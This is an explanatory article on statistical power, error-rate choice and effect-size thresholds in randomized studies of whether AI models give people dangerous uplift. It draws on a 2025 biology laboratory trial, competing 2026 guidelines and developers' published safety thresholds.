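# Statistical power and effect-size planning in studies of dangerous AI uplift

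## What an uplift study measures and how it can go wrong

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give the system to some participants but not others and compare the results. In AI safety, the tasks stand in for dangerous ones, such as steps towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers and governments use the results when deciding what safeguards a system needs.

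Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. A study with too few participants has low power, so it can easily find "no significant effect" even when the system makes its users more dangerous. Effect-size planning means deciding, before recruiting participants, how large an effect the study must be able to detect.

An uplift study compares what people can do with a model to what they can do without it. Other safety tests omit either the people or the comparison. Benchmarks put fixed questions to the model alone. In red teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from the model, but Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team reports rarely establish what a motivated person could have done with a search engine instead.

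Uplift studies are still few and mostly small. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies across biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. Fifteen were randomized trials with at least two groups, and the median sample was 110 participants. The name "uplift" implies an improvement that some studies do not find, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.

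### From randomization to result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that it describes as the largest public one of its kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to a control arm, which had the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to an AI arm, which had the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

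Random assignment stops anyone from steering the abler participants into one arm, and it lets researchers calculate how large a difference between the arms chance alone would produce. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomized trials in medicine, lists both among the reasons to randomize.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the trial used proxy tasks, safe laboratory exercises that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task had a measurable success criterion. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm a sample came from, although participants knew whether they had an LLM. The researchers registered in advance that their main outcome would be completing all three core tasks. They counted participants who dropped out as failures and kept them in their randomly assigned arm.

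Five of the 76 control participants succeeded (6.6%), and four of the 77 with LLMs (5.2%).

That comparison measures the effect of having *access* to the models, however much participants used them. Some participants in the AI arm barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. The trial therefore estimates what happens when novices in 2025 receive that year's models and four hours of training, not what a practised user could get from the same models.

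A different proxy can also give a very different answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems solved on a computer as novices with only the internet. The two studies differ in more than their tasks, so the proxy may not explain the whole gap, but a reader could not have predicted one result from the other.

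Paskov and colleagues sort these threats by the kind of validity they damage. A study loses construct validity when its tasks or conditions fail to represent what it is meant to measure. Hong and colleagues, for example, left out the acquisition of materials. It loses internal validity when the arms contaminate each other, as when control participants use AI on the side. Four of the 76 control participants admitted to doing so occasionally, but excluding them changed no conclusion. A study loses external validity when its result does not carry over to other people, settings or later models. Recruiting more participants fixes none of these problems, because a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance.

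### Three ways to express one result

With a success rate in each arm, researchers can state the effect in three ways. The *difference* subtracts the control rate from the AI rate and gives percentage points. The *risk ratio* divides the AI rate by the control rate; "risk" here means only the probability of the outcome. The *odds ratio* does the same division with odds, which are successes divided by failures. For the core tasks the calculations run:

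- difference: 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points
- risk ratio: (4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.79
- odds ratio: (4/73) ÷ (5/71) = 0.78

Vaccaro and colleagues propose U, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, as the main metric for safety work. For success rates, U is the risk ratio. A value of 1 means no change, and a value of 5 means that people with AI succeed five times as often.

In the core tasks, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal, as is usual when success is rare. Gallis and Turner (2019), in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, put the limit at a control success rate of about 10%. Above that rate, the two ratios diverge, and people often mistake one for the other. The first two rows of the table come from the laboratory trial. The last two use a pair of examples from *What's the Risk*, a guide to such ratios, with the odds ratios calculated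 from the same percentages.

| Control rate → AI rate | Difference (points) | Risk ratio (U) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, 6.6% → 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Cell culture alone, 55.3% → 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Illustration, 0.1% → 0.2% | +0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Illustration, 45% → 90% | +45 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

A headline could report the cell culture result as "25% more likely to succeed", "14 points higher" or "79% higher odds", all from the same counts. The contrast is greater in the illustrations, where a U of 2 describes both one extra success per thousand people and 45 extra per hundred. Zhang's ratio of 4.16 would also fit a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. This is why *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks for both an absolute and a relative effect whenever the outcome is success or failure, and warns that readers tend to overestimate the effect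 when shown only the relative figure.

U also has a ceiling that matters for safety thresholds. It cannot exceed 1 divided by the control arm's success rate, because no success rate can exceed 100%. In cell culture, 55.3% of the control arm succeeded, so even a 100% success rate with AI would have given a U of only 1.8.

Second, U has no finite value when nobody in the control arm succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if people truly cannot do the task unaided, but zero successes in a small sample is weak evidence of that. Zero successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4%, yet a single success in the AI arm would then raise the flag.

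### What chance can do to the result

A statistical test helps judge whether the gap between 6.6% and 5.2% is more than luck. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the true effect is zero, or U = 1. The *P value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test are correct. Hong and colleagues report P = 0.759. If LLMs made no difference, about three in four trials with nine successes in total would have at least four of them in the AI arm, so this result is unsurprising.

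*Alpha* is the P-value cut-off for calling a result statistically significant, and researchers fix it before the study. If alpha is 0.05 and the test's assumptions hold, at most about 5% of studies where no effect exists will give a false positive. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that alpha is part of the study design, while P is calculated from the data. Neither is the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

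A *one-sided* test checks for an effect in one direction only, here that AI improves performance. A *two-sided* test checks for a change in either direction, so it requires stronger evidence of improvement at the same alpha. The laboratory trial used a one-sided test, which suits a safety question. With five successes in the control arm, 13 of the 77 LLM users would have had to succeed for the result to be significant, a U of about 2.6. A two-sided test would have required 14. If 12 LLM users had succeeded, well over double the control rate, the result would still have been reported as "no significant difference".

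The *confidence interval* is more informative. A 95% interval contains the effect sizes that the data do not contradict at the 0.05 level, provided the statistical model is right. For the core tasks it runs from a U of 0.24 to a U of 2.62, so the data are compatible with a system that cuts success to a quarter and with one that doubles it. The 95% is how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true value over many studies, not the probability that this particular interval contains it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate their certainty.

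*Power* is the probability that a planned study will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose that LLMs doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. By the usual normal approximation, a trial with 76 people in each arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.05 would detect this about 39% of the time. *Beta*, the probability of missing an effect of that size, would be about 61%. A two-sided test would have power of about 27%. (Exact tests are stricter when counts are this small, so the real figures are lower.) If the true U were 5, the same one-sided trial would have power of about 99%. Calling a study "well powered" therefore means little without a stated effect size.

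Beta is the probability that a study misses a real effect. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* instead describes it as the proportion of non-significant results that are false negatives. Suppose 100 studies each have 80% power and an alpha of 0.05. If 10 of them test a dangerous system, about two will miss the danger, which is about 2% of the roughly 88 null results. If 50 of them test a dangerous system, about ten will miss it, which is about 17% of the roughly 58 null results. Beta is 20% in both cases. How much to trust a null result therefore depends partly on how likely it was beforehand that the system was dangerous, which a power calculation does not estimate.

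### Two kinds of error and what follows from them

Crossing the truth with the finding gives four combinations. What a developer or regulator does next depends on the rules in force. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set explicit thresholds, with mandatory review when U passes a fixed value, and under a regime of that kind the consequences would look roughly like this:

| | The system gives dangerous uplift | The system gives no uplift |
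|---|---|---|
| **Study reports uplift** | Correct warning. The developer strengthens safeguards, restricts access or delays release; the regulator opens a review. | False alarm. The same measures fall on a system that did not need them, and legitimate users lose access or time. |
| **Study reports no significant uplift** | Missed risk. The developer releases the system without extra safeguards, and nothing triggers a review. | Correct clearance. Release goes ahead with ordinary safeguards. |

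Nobody involved can tell the two cells in the bottom row apart, because the report and the decision are the same in both. A developer has a strong motive to repeat a study that raised a false alarm, but nobody has much reason to repeat one that missed a risk.

The table also leaves out the case of a real but small uplift, which large studies will encounter. A significance test checks only whether U differs from 1, so with enough participants a true U of 1.2 becomes statistically significant, even though it may be too small to change any safety decision. Greenland and colleagues make the general point that significance does not establish that an effect is important, and that a lack of significance does not establish that it is small.

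### The 2026 recommendation

Vaccaro and colleagues offer the most explicit statistical standard for closing that gap. Because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm, they argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science.

They propose planning the sample around the *smallest effect size of safety concern*, meaning the smallest uplift that would change a safety decision. Their example is a U of at least 5, though they do not derive this number. Because of the ceiling on U, this threshold can apply only to tasks on which no more than 20% of the control arm succeeds.

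The study should then have at least 95% power to detect that effect, with alpha at 0.05. They take this figure from the standard for many Registered Reports, which journals review before the results exist. A study that just meets this standard has a 5% chance of finding an effect if there is none (alpha) and a 5% chance of missing the effect if it is as large as assumed (beta). They do not specify whether the test should be one-sided or two-sided.

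Studies that test many outcomes usually apply a multiplicity correction, which sets a stricter alpha for each test to limit false alarms overall. The Bonferroni correction, for instance, divides alpha by the number of tests. Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. They ask researchers to report P values with and without correction, along with full effect sizes and confidence intervals.

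After a non-significant result, they call for an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". Their example is two one-sided tests (TOST). Researchers set in advance the bounds within which an effect would be too small to matter for policy, then test whether the data rule out effects beyond each bound. Researchers may claim that any uplift is acceptably small only if both tests succeed.

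The last element is preregistration, a dated public or confidential record of the plan made before data collection begins. Because an uplift protocol can itself reveal dangerous methods, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes host a secure track with restricted access and independent review of methods. In their position paper, they base the case for these rules on established practice in other fields and do not calculate how many participants a study would need to follow them.

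## Setting error rates when a missed risk costs more

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard of 95% power at an alpha of 0.05, and they consider a missed risk worse than a false alarm. Whether the standard fits that view depends on how much worse a miss is, how likely the danger was before the study, and how many people the study can recruit. A short calculation combines these factors.

### The expected cost of a test

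Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a study reports uplift and will release the system without them if it does not. To keep the arithmetic simple, allow only two possibilities: either the system gives the smallest uplift that matters, or it gives none. Weighting each error by its probability and its cost gives

expected cost = P(risk) × beta × cost of a miss + P(no risk) × alpha × cost of a false alarm

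where P(risk) is the probability, judged before the study, that the system is dangerous.

This example assumes, for illustration only, that P(risk) is 30% and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, with losses of 10 and 1. With the laboratory trial's size and base rate (76 people per arm, 6.6%) and a worrying uplift of U = 2, beta is about 0.61 at a one-sided alpha of 0.05. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.61 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 1, or about 1.86, and nearly all of it comes from misses. Raising alpha to 0.20 increases power from 39% to about 70% and reduces the expected loss to 1.04.

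How far should alpha rise? Each increase adds false alarms and removes misses. At first the exchange is very favourable, because power climbs steeply when alpha is small, but the curve flattens as alpha grows. The best alpha is the point where the slope of the power curve has fallen to

K = [P(no risk) × cost of a false alarm] ÷ [P(risk) × cost of a miss]

In the illustration, K is 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.23. Alpha, the false-alarm rate, should rise until another percentage point adds only 0.23 percentage points of power.

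Let S be the assumed difference between the arms divided by its standard error, which is 1.37 here, and suppose the test flags a risk when the observed difference exceeds z standard errors. Under the normal approximation, expected loss is lowest when z = S/2 + ln(K)/S. This gives z = 0.68 − 1.06 = −0.38, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.65 and power of about 96%.

A negative z looks strange. It means that the developer adds safeguards even when the two arms tie, and holds back only if the AI arm does *worse* by nearly two percentage points. The laboratory trial's actual result, one success fewer with LLMs than without, falls almost exactly on that line. (Its P value is 0.64 by the normal approximation and 0.76 by the exact test.)

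The table applies several rules to 100 such trials, 30 of them on dangerous systems.

| Rule | Risks missed (of 30) | False alarms (of 70) | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never add safeguards | 30 | 0 | – | 300 |
| Alpha 0.005 | 27 | 0.4 | 91% | 266 |
| Alpha 0.05 | 18 | 3.5 | 77% | 186 |
| Alpha 0.20 | 9 | 14 | 60% | 104 |
| Alpha 0.65 | 1 | 45 | 39% | 57 |
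| Always add safeguards | 0 | 70 | 30% | 70 |

In the last row, which matters most, a developer who skipped the trials and put safeguards on every system would bear a cost of 70, well under half the cost of running the trials and acting on their results at alpha 0.05. At these stakes, any alpha below about 0.38 does worse than blanket safeguards without a study, and even the best rule improves on them by only 13 units. The figure of 0.65 reflects how little a trial with 76 people per arm can add to the decision-maker's existing beliefs and fears about the risk, so it doesn't justify announcing discoveries at P < 0.65.

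### How the best alpha moves

The next table gives the best one-sided alpha for detecting U = 2 from the same 6.6% base rate, under different stakes and sample sizes.

| P(risk), cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | 76 per arm | 200 per arm | 400 per arm | 800 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, ten times | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 10%, ten times | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 30%, equal | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
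| 30%, ten times | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 30%, a hundred times | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

In the original illustration, the conventional 0.05 threshold becomes the best choice only at about 650 people per arm, because a test that strict still has about 99% power with that many participants.

In the first row, the danger is very improbable, so doing nothing is the sensible default, and a small study calls for a strict alpha because its evidence is too weak to overturn that default. In the 30% rows with harmful misses, the default is to act. In both cases, a weak study should barely change the decision that would have been made without it.

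The best alpha depends on the effect size as well as the stakes. If the smallest uplift worth worrying about were U = 5, a trial with 76 people per arm would have ample power, and the best alpha under the original stakes would be between 0.03 and 0.04. The figure of 0.65 is so high because a small trial is being used to detect a doubling of a low success rate.

The method has two weaknesses. The model allows only two values of U, but real systems can have others, such as 1.4 or 3. More seriously, anyone can push alpha towards 1 by naming a large enough catastrophe, which makes the study irrelevant, as begins to happen in the bottom row. The formula makes people state a cost ratio but cannot show that the ratio is right.

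### What the conventional rates imply

Most researchers aim for 80% power at an alpha of 0.05, which means accepting four misses for every false positive if real and absent effects are equally common. In *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, a guide to software for choosing alpha, Lakens and Maier (2025) trace this convention to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed 80% power in 1988 to go with the customary 5% alpha. His proposal amounts to treating a false positive as four times as bad as a miss. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that a miss is the worse error in uplift studies, this weighting is backwards for them.

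Their standard of 95% power is a large improvement on 80%, but it only makes the two error rates equal, at 5% each. If they believe a missed risk is worse than a false alarm, they would seem to need a lower rate of misses than of false alarms. Detecting U = 2 with 95% power at a one-sided alpha of 0.05 takes about 440 people per arm. With the same sample and the stakes of the illustration, the best alpha is about 0.11, which raises power to 98% and lowers the expected cost by roughly a quarter.

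A researcher who uses a fixed alpha, even out of habit, is assuming something about how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Running the calculation backwards gives that ratio. In a trial with 76 people per arm and a 30% chance that the AI is dangerous, an alpha of 0.05 is the best choice only if a false alarm is 1.6 times as bad as a miss, and an alpha of 0.005 only if it is 5.7 times as bad.

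Two ways of deriving error rates from a cost ratio give different answers. *Balancing* makes the cost-weighted error rates equal, so a miss ten times as costly as a false positive gets a beta one tenth the size of alpha. *Minimizing* finds the lowest total cost, as in the derivation above. Lakens and Maier work through a two-group experiment with 64 people per group and a medium-sized effect. If false positives are four times as costly as misses, balancing gives the conventional alpha of 5% and beta of 20%, while minimizing gives an alpha of 3.3% and a beta of 25%. When the two errors are equally costly, minimizing gives an alpha of 10% and a beta of 12%. Over 2,000 studies, half of them with a real effect, those rates produce 222 wrong conclusions, compared with 250 at the conventional rates. The reduction is modest because the conventional design was already adequate.

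The journal article *Justify Your Alpha*, which *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* accompanies, gives another reason to tighten alpha in very large studies. When power is very high, a P value just under 0.05 can be more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. A fixed alpha of 0.05 can therefore be too loose for a very large study and too strict for a small one.

### Choosing alpha case by case

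The idea that alpha should fit the problem dates from the beginning of testing theory, and using 0.05 for every problem became a habit later. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the framework of two error rates, treated a test as a rule for limiting mistakes over many uses. Neyman remarked in 1957 that the level of significance should depend on "quite a few circumstances that vary from one particular problem to the next" (quoted in Lakens, 2019).

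Ecologists have pressed this point hardest, because a false negative in their field can mean a poisoned river. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) applies the same expected-cost calculation to published work. One study had compared tadpole numbers in eight lakes that never held fish with numbers in three lakes from which people had removed introduced trout. Its author found P = 0.14 and reported no difference. At an alpha of 0.05, the study had a 74% chance of missing a difference of one standard deviation. With equal costs for the two kinds of error and equal prior odds, the best alpha was 0.27, which made the difference significant. Mudge and colleagues conclude that the data favoured a difference over no difference, but that three lakes were too few for any strong conclusion.

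Their method also lowers alpha. In a study of gene expression in 43 men, where only a very strong relationship would have mattered, the best alpha was about 0.00003, so a published P value of 0.0012 was no longer significant. In a third example, with 30 fields on three soil types, the best alpha was 0.007 when a false positive was treated as four times as serious as a miss, and 0.028 when it was treated as a quarter as serious.

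Mudge and colleagues treat false alarms and missed risks as equally serious by default, and they want a strong justification for any other weighting. In a trial with 76 people per arm and even odds of danger, this default still gives an alpha of about 0.25. The case for relaxing alpha in small uplift studies therefore does not depend entirely on believing that missed risks are worse.

They also point out that a fixed alpha of 0.05 rewards companies for commissioning environmental studies too small to detect anything but extreme damage. An AI developer whose release depends on a non-significant result has the same incentive, because a smaller trial will make its product appear safer. In *Evidence that study-specific optimal α levels offer substantial benefits over using α=0.05* (2012), Mudge argues that Canada's national programme for monitoring environmental effects would have made fewer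 errors overall with a study-specific alpha.

Drug approval is a closer parallel, since a regulator must decide after each trial and both errors hurt people. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the alpha that minimizes expected harm to patients for 25 leading causes of death. Here a false positive means approving a useless drug with side effects, and a miss means rejecting a drug that works. They estimated the harm from each error using American data on death and disability. They also counted harm during the trial, because a longer trial exposes more people to a useless drug or delays a good one.

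For pancreatic cancer, the severity score was 0.71, against 0.07 for the adverse effects of treatment. A miss therefore counted about ten times as much as a false positive, the same ratio as in the illustration above. The best one-sided alpha was 27.9%, compared with the customary 2.5%. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, the best alpha was 1.2%, stricter than the customary level. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

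Those figures show that the method can run on real data, but it needs records like the annual counts of pancreatic cancer deaths that health agencies keep. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so the cost ratio for an uplift study has to come from judgment. Mudge and colleagues suggest that stakeholders agree on a ratio when the costs can't be measured in money. Drug regulators have not abandoned fixed error rates. *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the American regulator's guidance, notes with some disappointment that the first design approach the guidance proposes is calibration to the false-positive rate.

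### What a false alarm costs

The argument for a lenient alpha depends on the claim that false alarms do little harm. Vaccaro and colleagues rank the harms of false alarms and missed risks but do not give a ratio between them.

A false alarm can lead the developer to block useful help. The most direct harm is that every legitimate user loses that help for as long as the block lasts. Students and vaccine researchers, for example, want much the same help that would make a novice better at handling viruses. A needless block is certain to do some harm, whereas a missed risk does harm only if somebody exploits the capability.

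Restrictions also cost the developer money and may delay a launch, because staff must build and maintain safeguards. Customers may move to a competitor whose system gives the same help with fewer checks. If they do, the restriction would not reduce the danger that the study wrongly reported, even if that danger were real.

Lost credibility is harder to quantify, and the formula leaves it out because it gives every false alarm the same weight and treats each decision as independent. At alpha 0.65 in the first table, 61% of alarms are false. A regulator who reviewed 74 alarms and found 45 of them false would soon stop treating new ones as urgent. If false alarms make people ignore real ones, each false alarm makes future misses more likely, so the true cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is lower than it looks. With a ratio of three instead of ten, the best alpha in the illustration falls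 from 0.65 to 0.31.

Many false alarms can be corrected. A developer can run a second, larger study and lift the restriction, so the harm may last only months. A miss can be permanent, because a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) cannot recall them if a later study finds the risk. The ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm therefore depends on which two actions the developer is choosing between. It will be lower for a reversible release behind a monitored interface than for a release of open weights.

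### The case for 0.005

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes the opposite position from Vaccaro and colleagues. It sets the threshold for novel causal claims about AI at P < 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05 (guideline 1), and tells researchers to plan their sample sizes with an alpha no higher than that (guideline 9). This threshold comes from a 2018 proposal by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues to redefine statistical significance across the sciences.

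There are good reasons to guard against false positives. The field is young, so an early false finding can set a precedent that later studies and policies build on. Researchers also make many choices about models, prompts, scoring and analysis, and each one could produce a significant result by accident. The real false-positive rate can therefore be much higher than a nominal alpha of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines* cites recent evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about half of published claims hold up when researchers collect new data, and that the effects in those repeat studies are typically less than half as large as the originals.

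It also warns of the *winner's curse*: when a small study reaches significance, luck has usually inflated its estimate. In the laboratory trial, only an observed U of about 2.6 or more could have reached significance at 0.05, so if the true U were 2, every significant result would have exaggerated it. A stricter alpha makes the exaggeration worse unless the sample also grows. At 0.005, the trial would have needed 18 successes among the LLM users to reach significance, a U of about 3.6.

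The guidelines acknowledge that a stricter alpha requires more participants. Where the field has no benchmark, they advise planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. This measure suits test scores better than rare successes. They do not set a target for power. At the usual 80% power, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 296 people per arm with a two-sided alpha of 0.005, compared with 175 per arm at 0.05. Both far exceed the median of 110 total participants that Paskov and colleagues found.

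For a doubling from the 6.6% base rate, with a one-sided test, the price is as follows:

| | Alpha 0.05 | Alpha 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| People per arm for 80% power | about 250 | about 475 |
| People per arm for 95% power | about 440 | about 720 |
| Power with 76 per arm | 39% | 11% |

A team that moves from a threshold of 0.05 to 0.005 keeps its power if it can pay for the larger sample, but otherwise it misses more risks. Among the 100 trials in the first table, the change avoids about three false alarms and adds about eight misses, which makes sense only if one considers a false alarm more than twice as bad as a miss. Even with 475 people per arm, enough for 80% power at 0.005, the stricter threshold has about four times the expected loss of 0.05 under the illustration's stakes.

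The guidelines allow looser thresholds than the headline number for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. They also recommend reading P values as a continuous measure of evidence, reporting exact values with effect sizes and intervals, and describing results as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong". According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research, and it should go through expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses it to inform policy.

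Much of the disagreement comes from scope. *Principles and Guidelines* covers every kind of AI trial, including studies of whether AI makes programmers or doctors more productive. In those studies, a false positive encourages people to adopt a tool that does not work, and the guidelines list hasty deployment and damaged trust among the harms of overestimating AI. In a study of dangerous uplift, a false positive leads to more caution, so a threshold that guards against hasty deployment in productivity studies can promote it here.

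### A claim and a decision

Both camps could be right if a scientific claim and a precautionary decision need different thresholds. Philosophers have argued over whether such claims and decisions can be separated, in a debate about *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that choosing a significance level is partly an ethical decision in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

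Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments by reporting the strength of the evidence and leaving the decision to others. Reporting a probability of, say, 0.8 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, which requires the same kind of judgment. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument fails as he stated it, but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise policymakers. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, goes further, drawing on studies of dioxin to argue that scientists should weigh the consequences of error in their scientific work whenever those consequences extend beyond science. A toxicologist who sets the significance level for a cancer study in animals is already trading false positives against false negatives.

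The overview *Inductive Risk* describes one attempt to limit the argument by claiming that it causes serious trouble only in policy advice and perhaps in science done in a hurry. Uplift studies would still be affected because they fit both descriptions. Developers and governments commission them to inform release decisions, and the models change faster than the trials can finish.

The reply to Rudner is still useful in practice, because a P value, an effect size and a confidence interval do not change with the reader's view of how bad each error would be, even if someone's values shaped the study that produced them. Suppose that 14 of the 77 LLM users had succeeded, against five of the 76 controls. U would be about 2.8 and the one-sided P value about 0.03. Under the 2026 guidelines, that would be too weak for a novel causal claim, and a journal could reasonably ask for a replication. A developer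 who thought a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should have added safeguards on much weaker evidence. These responses are consistent as long as the developer does not present its safeguards as proof of uplift and no one treats the journal's caution as a finding of safety.

Separate thresholds are open to abuse if people choose them after seeing the results. A developer who sees P = 0.08 can then decide that false alarms are serious enough to justify a stricter threshold. Rudner thought that objectivity lay at least partly in being precise about the value judgments in an inquiry. For an uplift study, this means recording the assumed prior, the relative weight given to missed risks and false alarms, and the resulting alpha before the data arrive, along with the range of alphas that other defensible weights would give and the action each threshold triggers. A lenient alpha suits a decision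 to run a larger repeat study, because little is lost if that study proves unnecessary. Withdrawing a widely used system has much more serious consequences, so it should require correspondingly stronger evidence.

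## Choosing the smallest effect that matters for safety

The best alpha depends heavily on the smallest uplift a study needs to detect. Somebody has to choose that uplift before the study begins, and it is easy to choose the wrong kind of number.

Only the smallest uplift that would change a decision can serve as a safety threshold, and it does not depend on forecasts or the study's budget. Researchers may instead plan around the effect they expect. Before the laboratory trial in Massachusetts, the median forecaster predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without LLMs and 27% with them, a U of 2.25. Researchers may also plan around the smallest effect their budget allows them to detect. At the 6.6% base rate, 76 people per arm give 80% power only when U is about 3 or more (with a one-sided alpha of 0.05). Neither value of U shows how much uplift would be dangerous.

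The general literature calls this the smallest effect size of interest. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, advises researchers to choose and justify this threshold on practical, clinical or economic grounds before seeing the data. To show that uplift exceeds the threshold, not just that U is above 1, researchers need a *minimum-effect test*, which uses the threshold as the null hypothesis.

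*A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* (2019) warns that a smallest effect of interest often serves as an implicit justification for small samples. A team that can afford 76 people per arm can declare that only a U of 3 matters, and its plan will look rigorous even though the team chose the threshold to fit its budget.

### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

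Developers publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. These frameworks are an obvious place to look for a threshold because crossing one triggers a real decision. However, most of their wording is qualitative. Vaccaro and colleagues cite OpenAI's promise to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Google's promise to track assistance with "high impact cyber attacks".

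Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report that accompanied the models, described the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 concerned models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes. "Significantly" here means "by a lot" and does not refer to statistical significance.

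The same card does give numbers for one trial, in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. An uplift of at least 5 would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic attributes both limits to its "threat analysis" but does not publish the calculation, so outsiders cannot check either limit.

The upper limit was also impossible to reach. The control group scored 25% on average, so even a perfect score with AI would have given a U of only 4. Anthropic offered an alternative criterion, "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible to meet too, because it would have required a score of 105%. A control score of 20% and an AI-group score of 100% would exactly meet both criteria, so the limits may have come from an assumed control score of about 20%.

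Anthropic used judgment in applying these limits. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the "acceptable" limit of 2.8, but the company considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic preregistered a lower threshold in a trial where PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Either an uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 would be "an important signal" of increasing capability. Anthropic called these thresholds highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and reserved the right to change them.

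The measured uplift was 1.97. Dividing the AI group's score of 0.668 by that uplift gives a control score of about 0.34, so the AI group needed 0.68 to double it. In the earlier trial of Opus 4, where participants had two days instead of four, the control score was about 0.27, and doubling it would have required 0.55. The score needed to meet a threshold stated as a ratio therefore changes with the control group's score. Statisticians face a similar problem when they express a bound in standard deviations. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) cautions that researchers cannot simply set such a bound and then use the usual test.

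More recent thresholds have moved back towards qualitative descriptions. Anthropic adopted a new version of its scaling policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, part of an independent summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the new version as putting less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall risk. The policy's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, a model would have to perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team to cross CB-2. In one uplift trial, graders looked for a plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable, and found none. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

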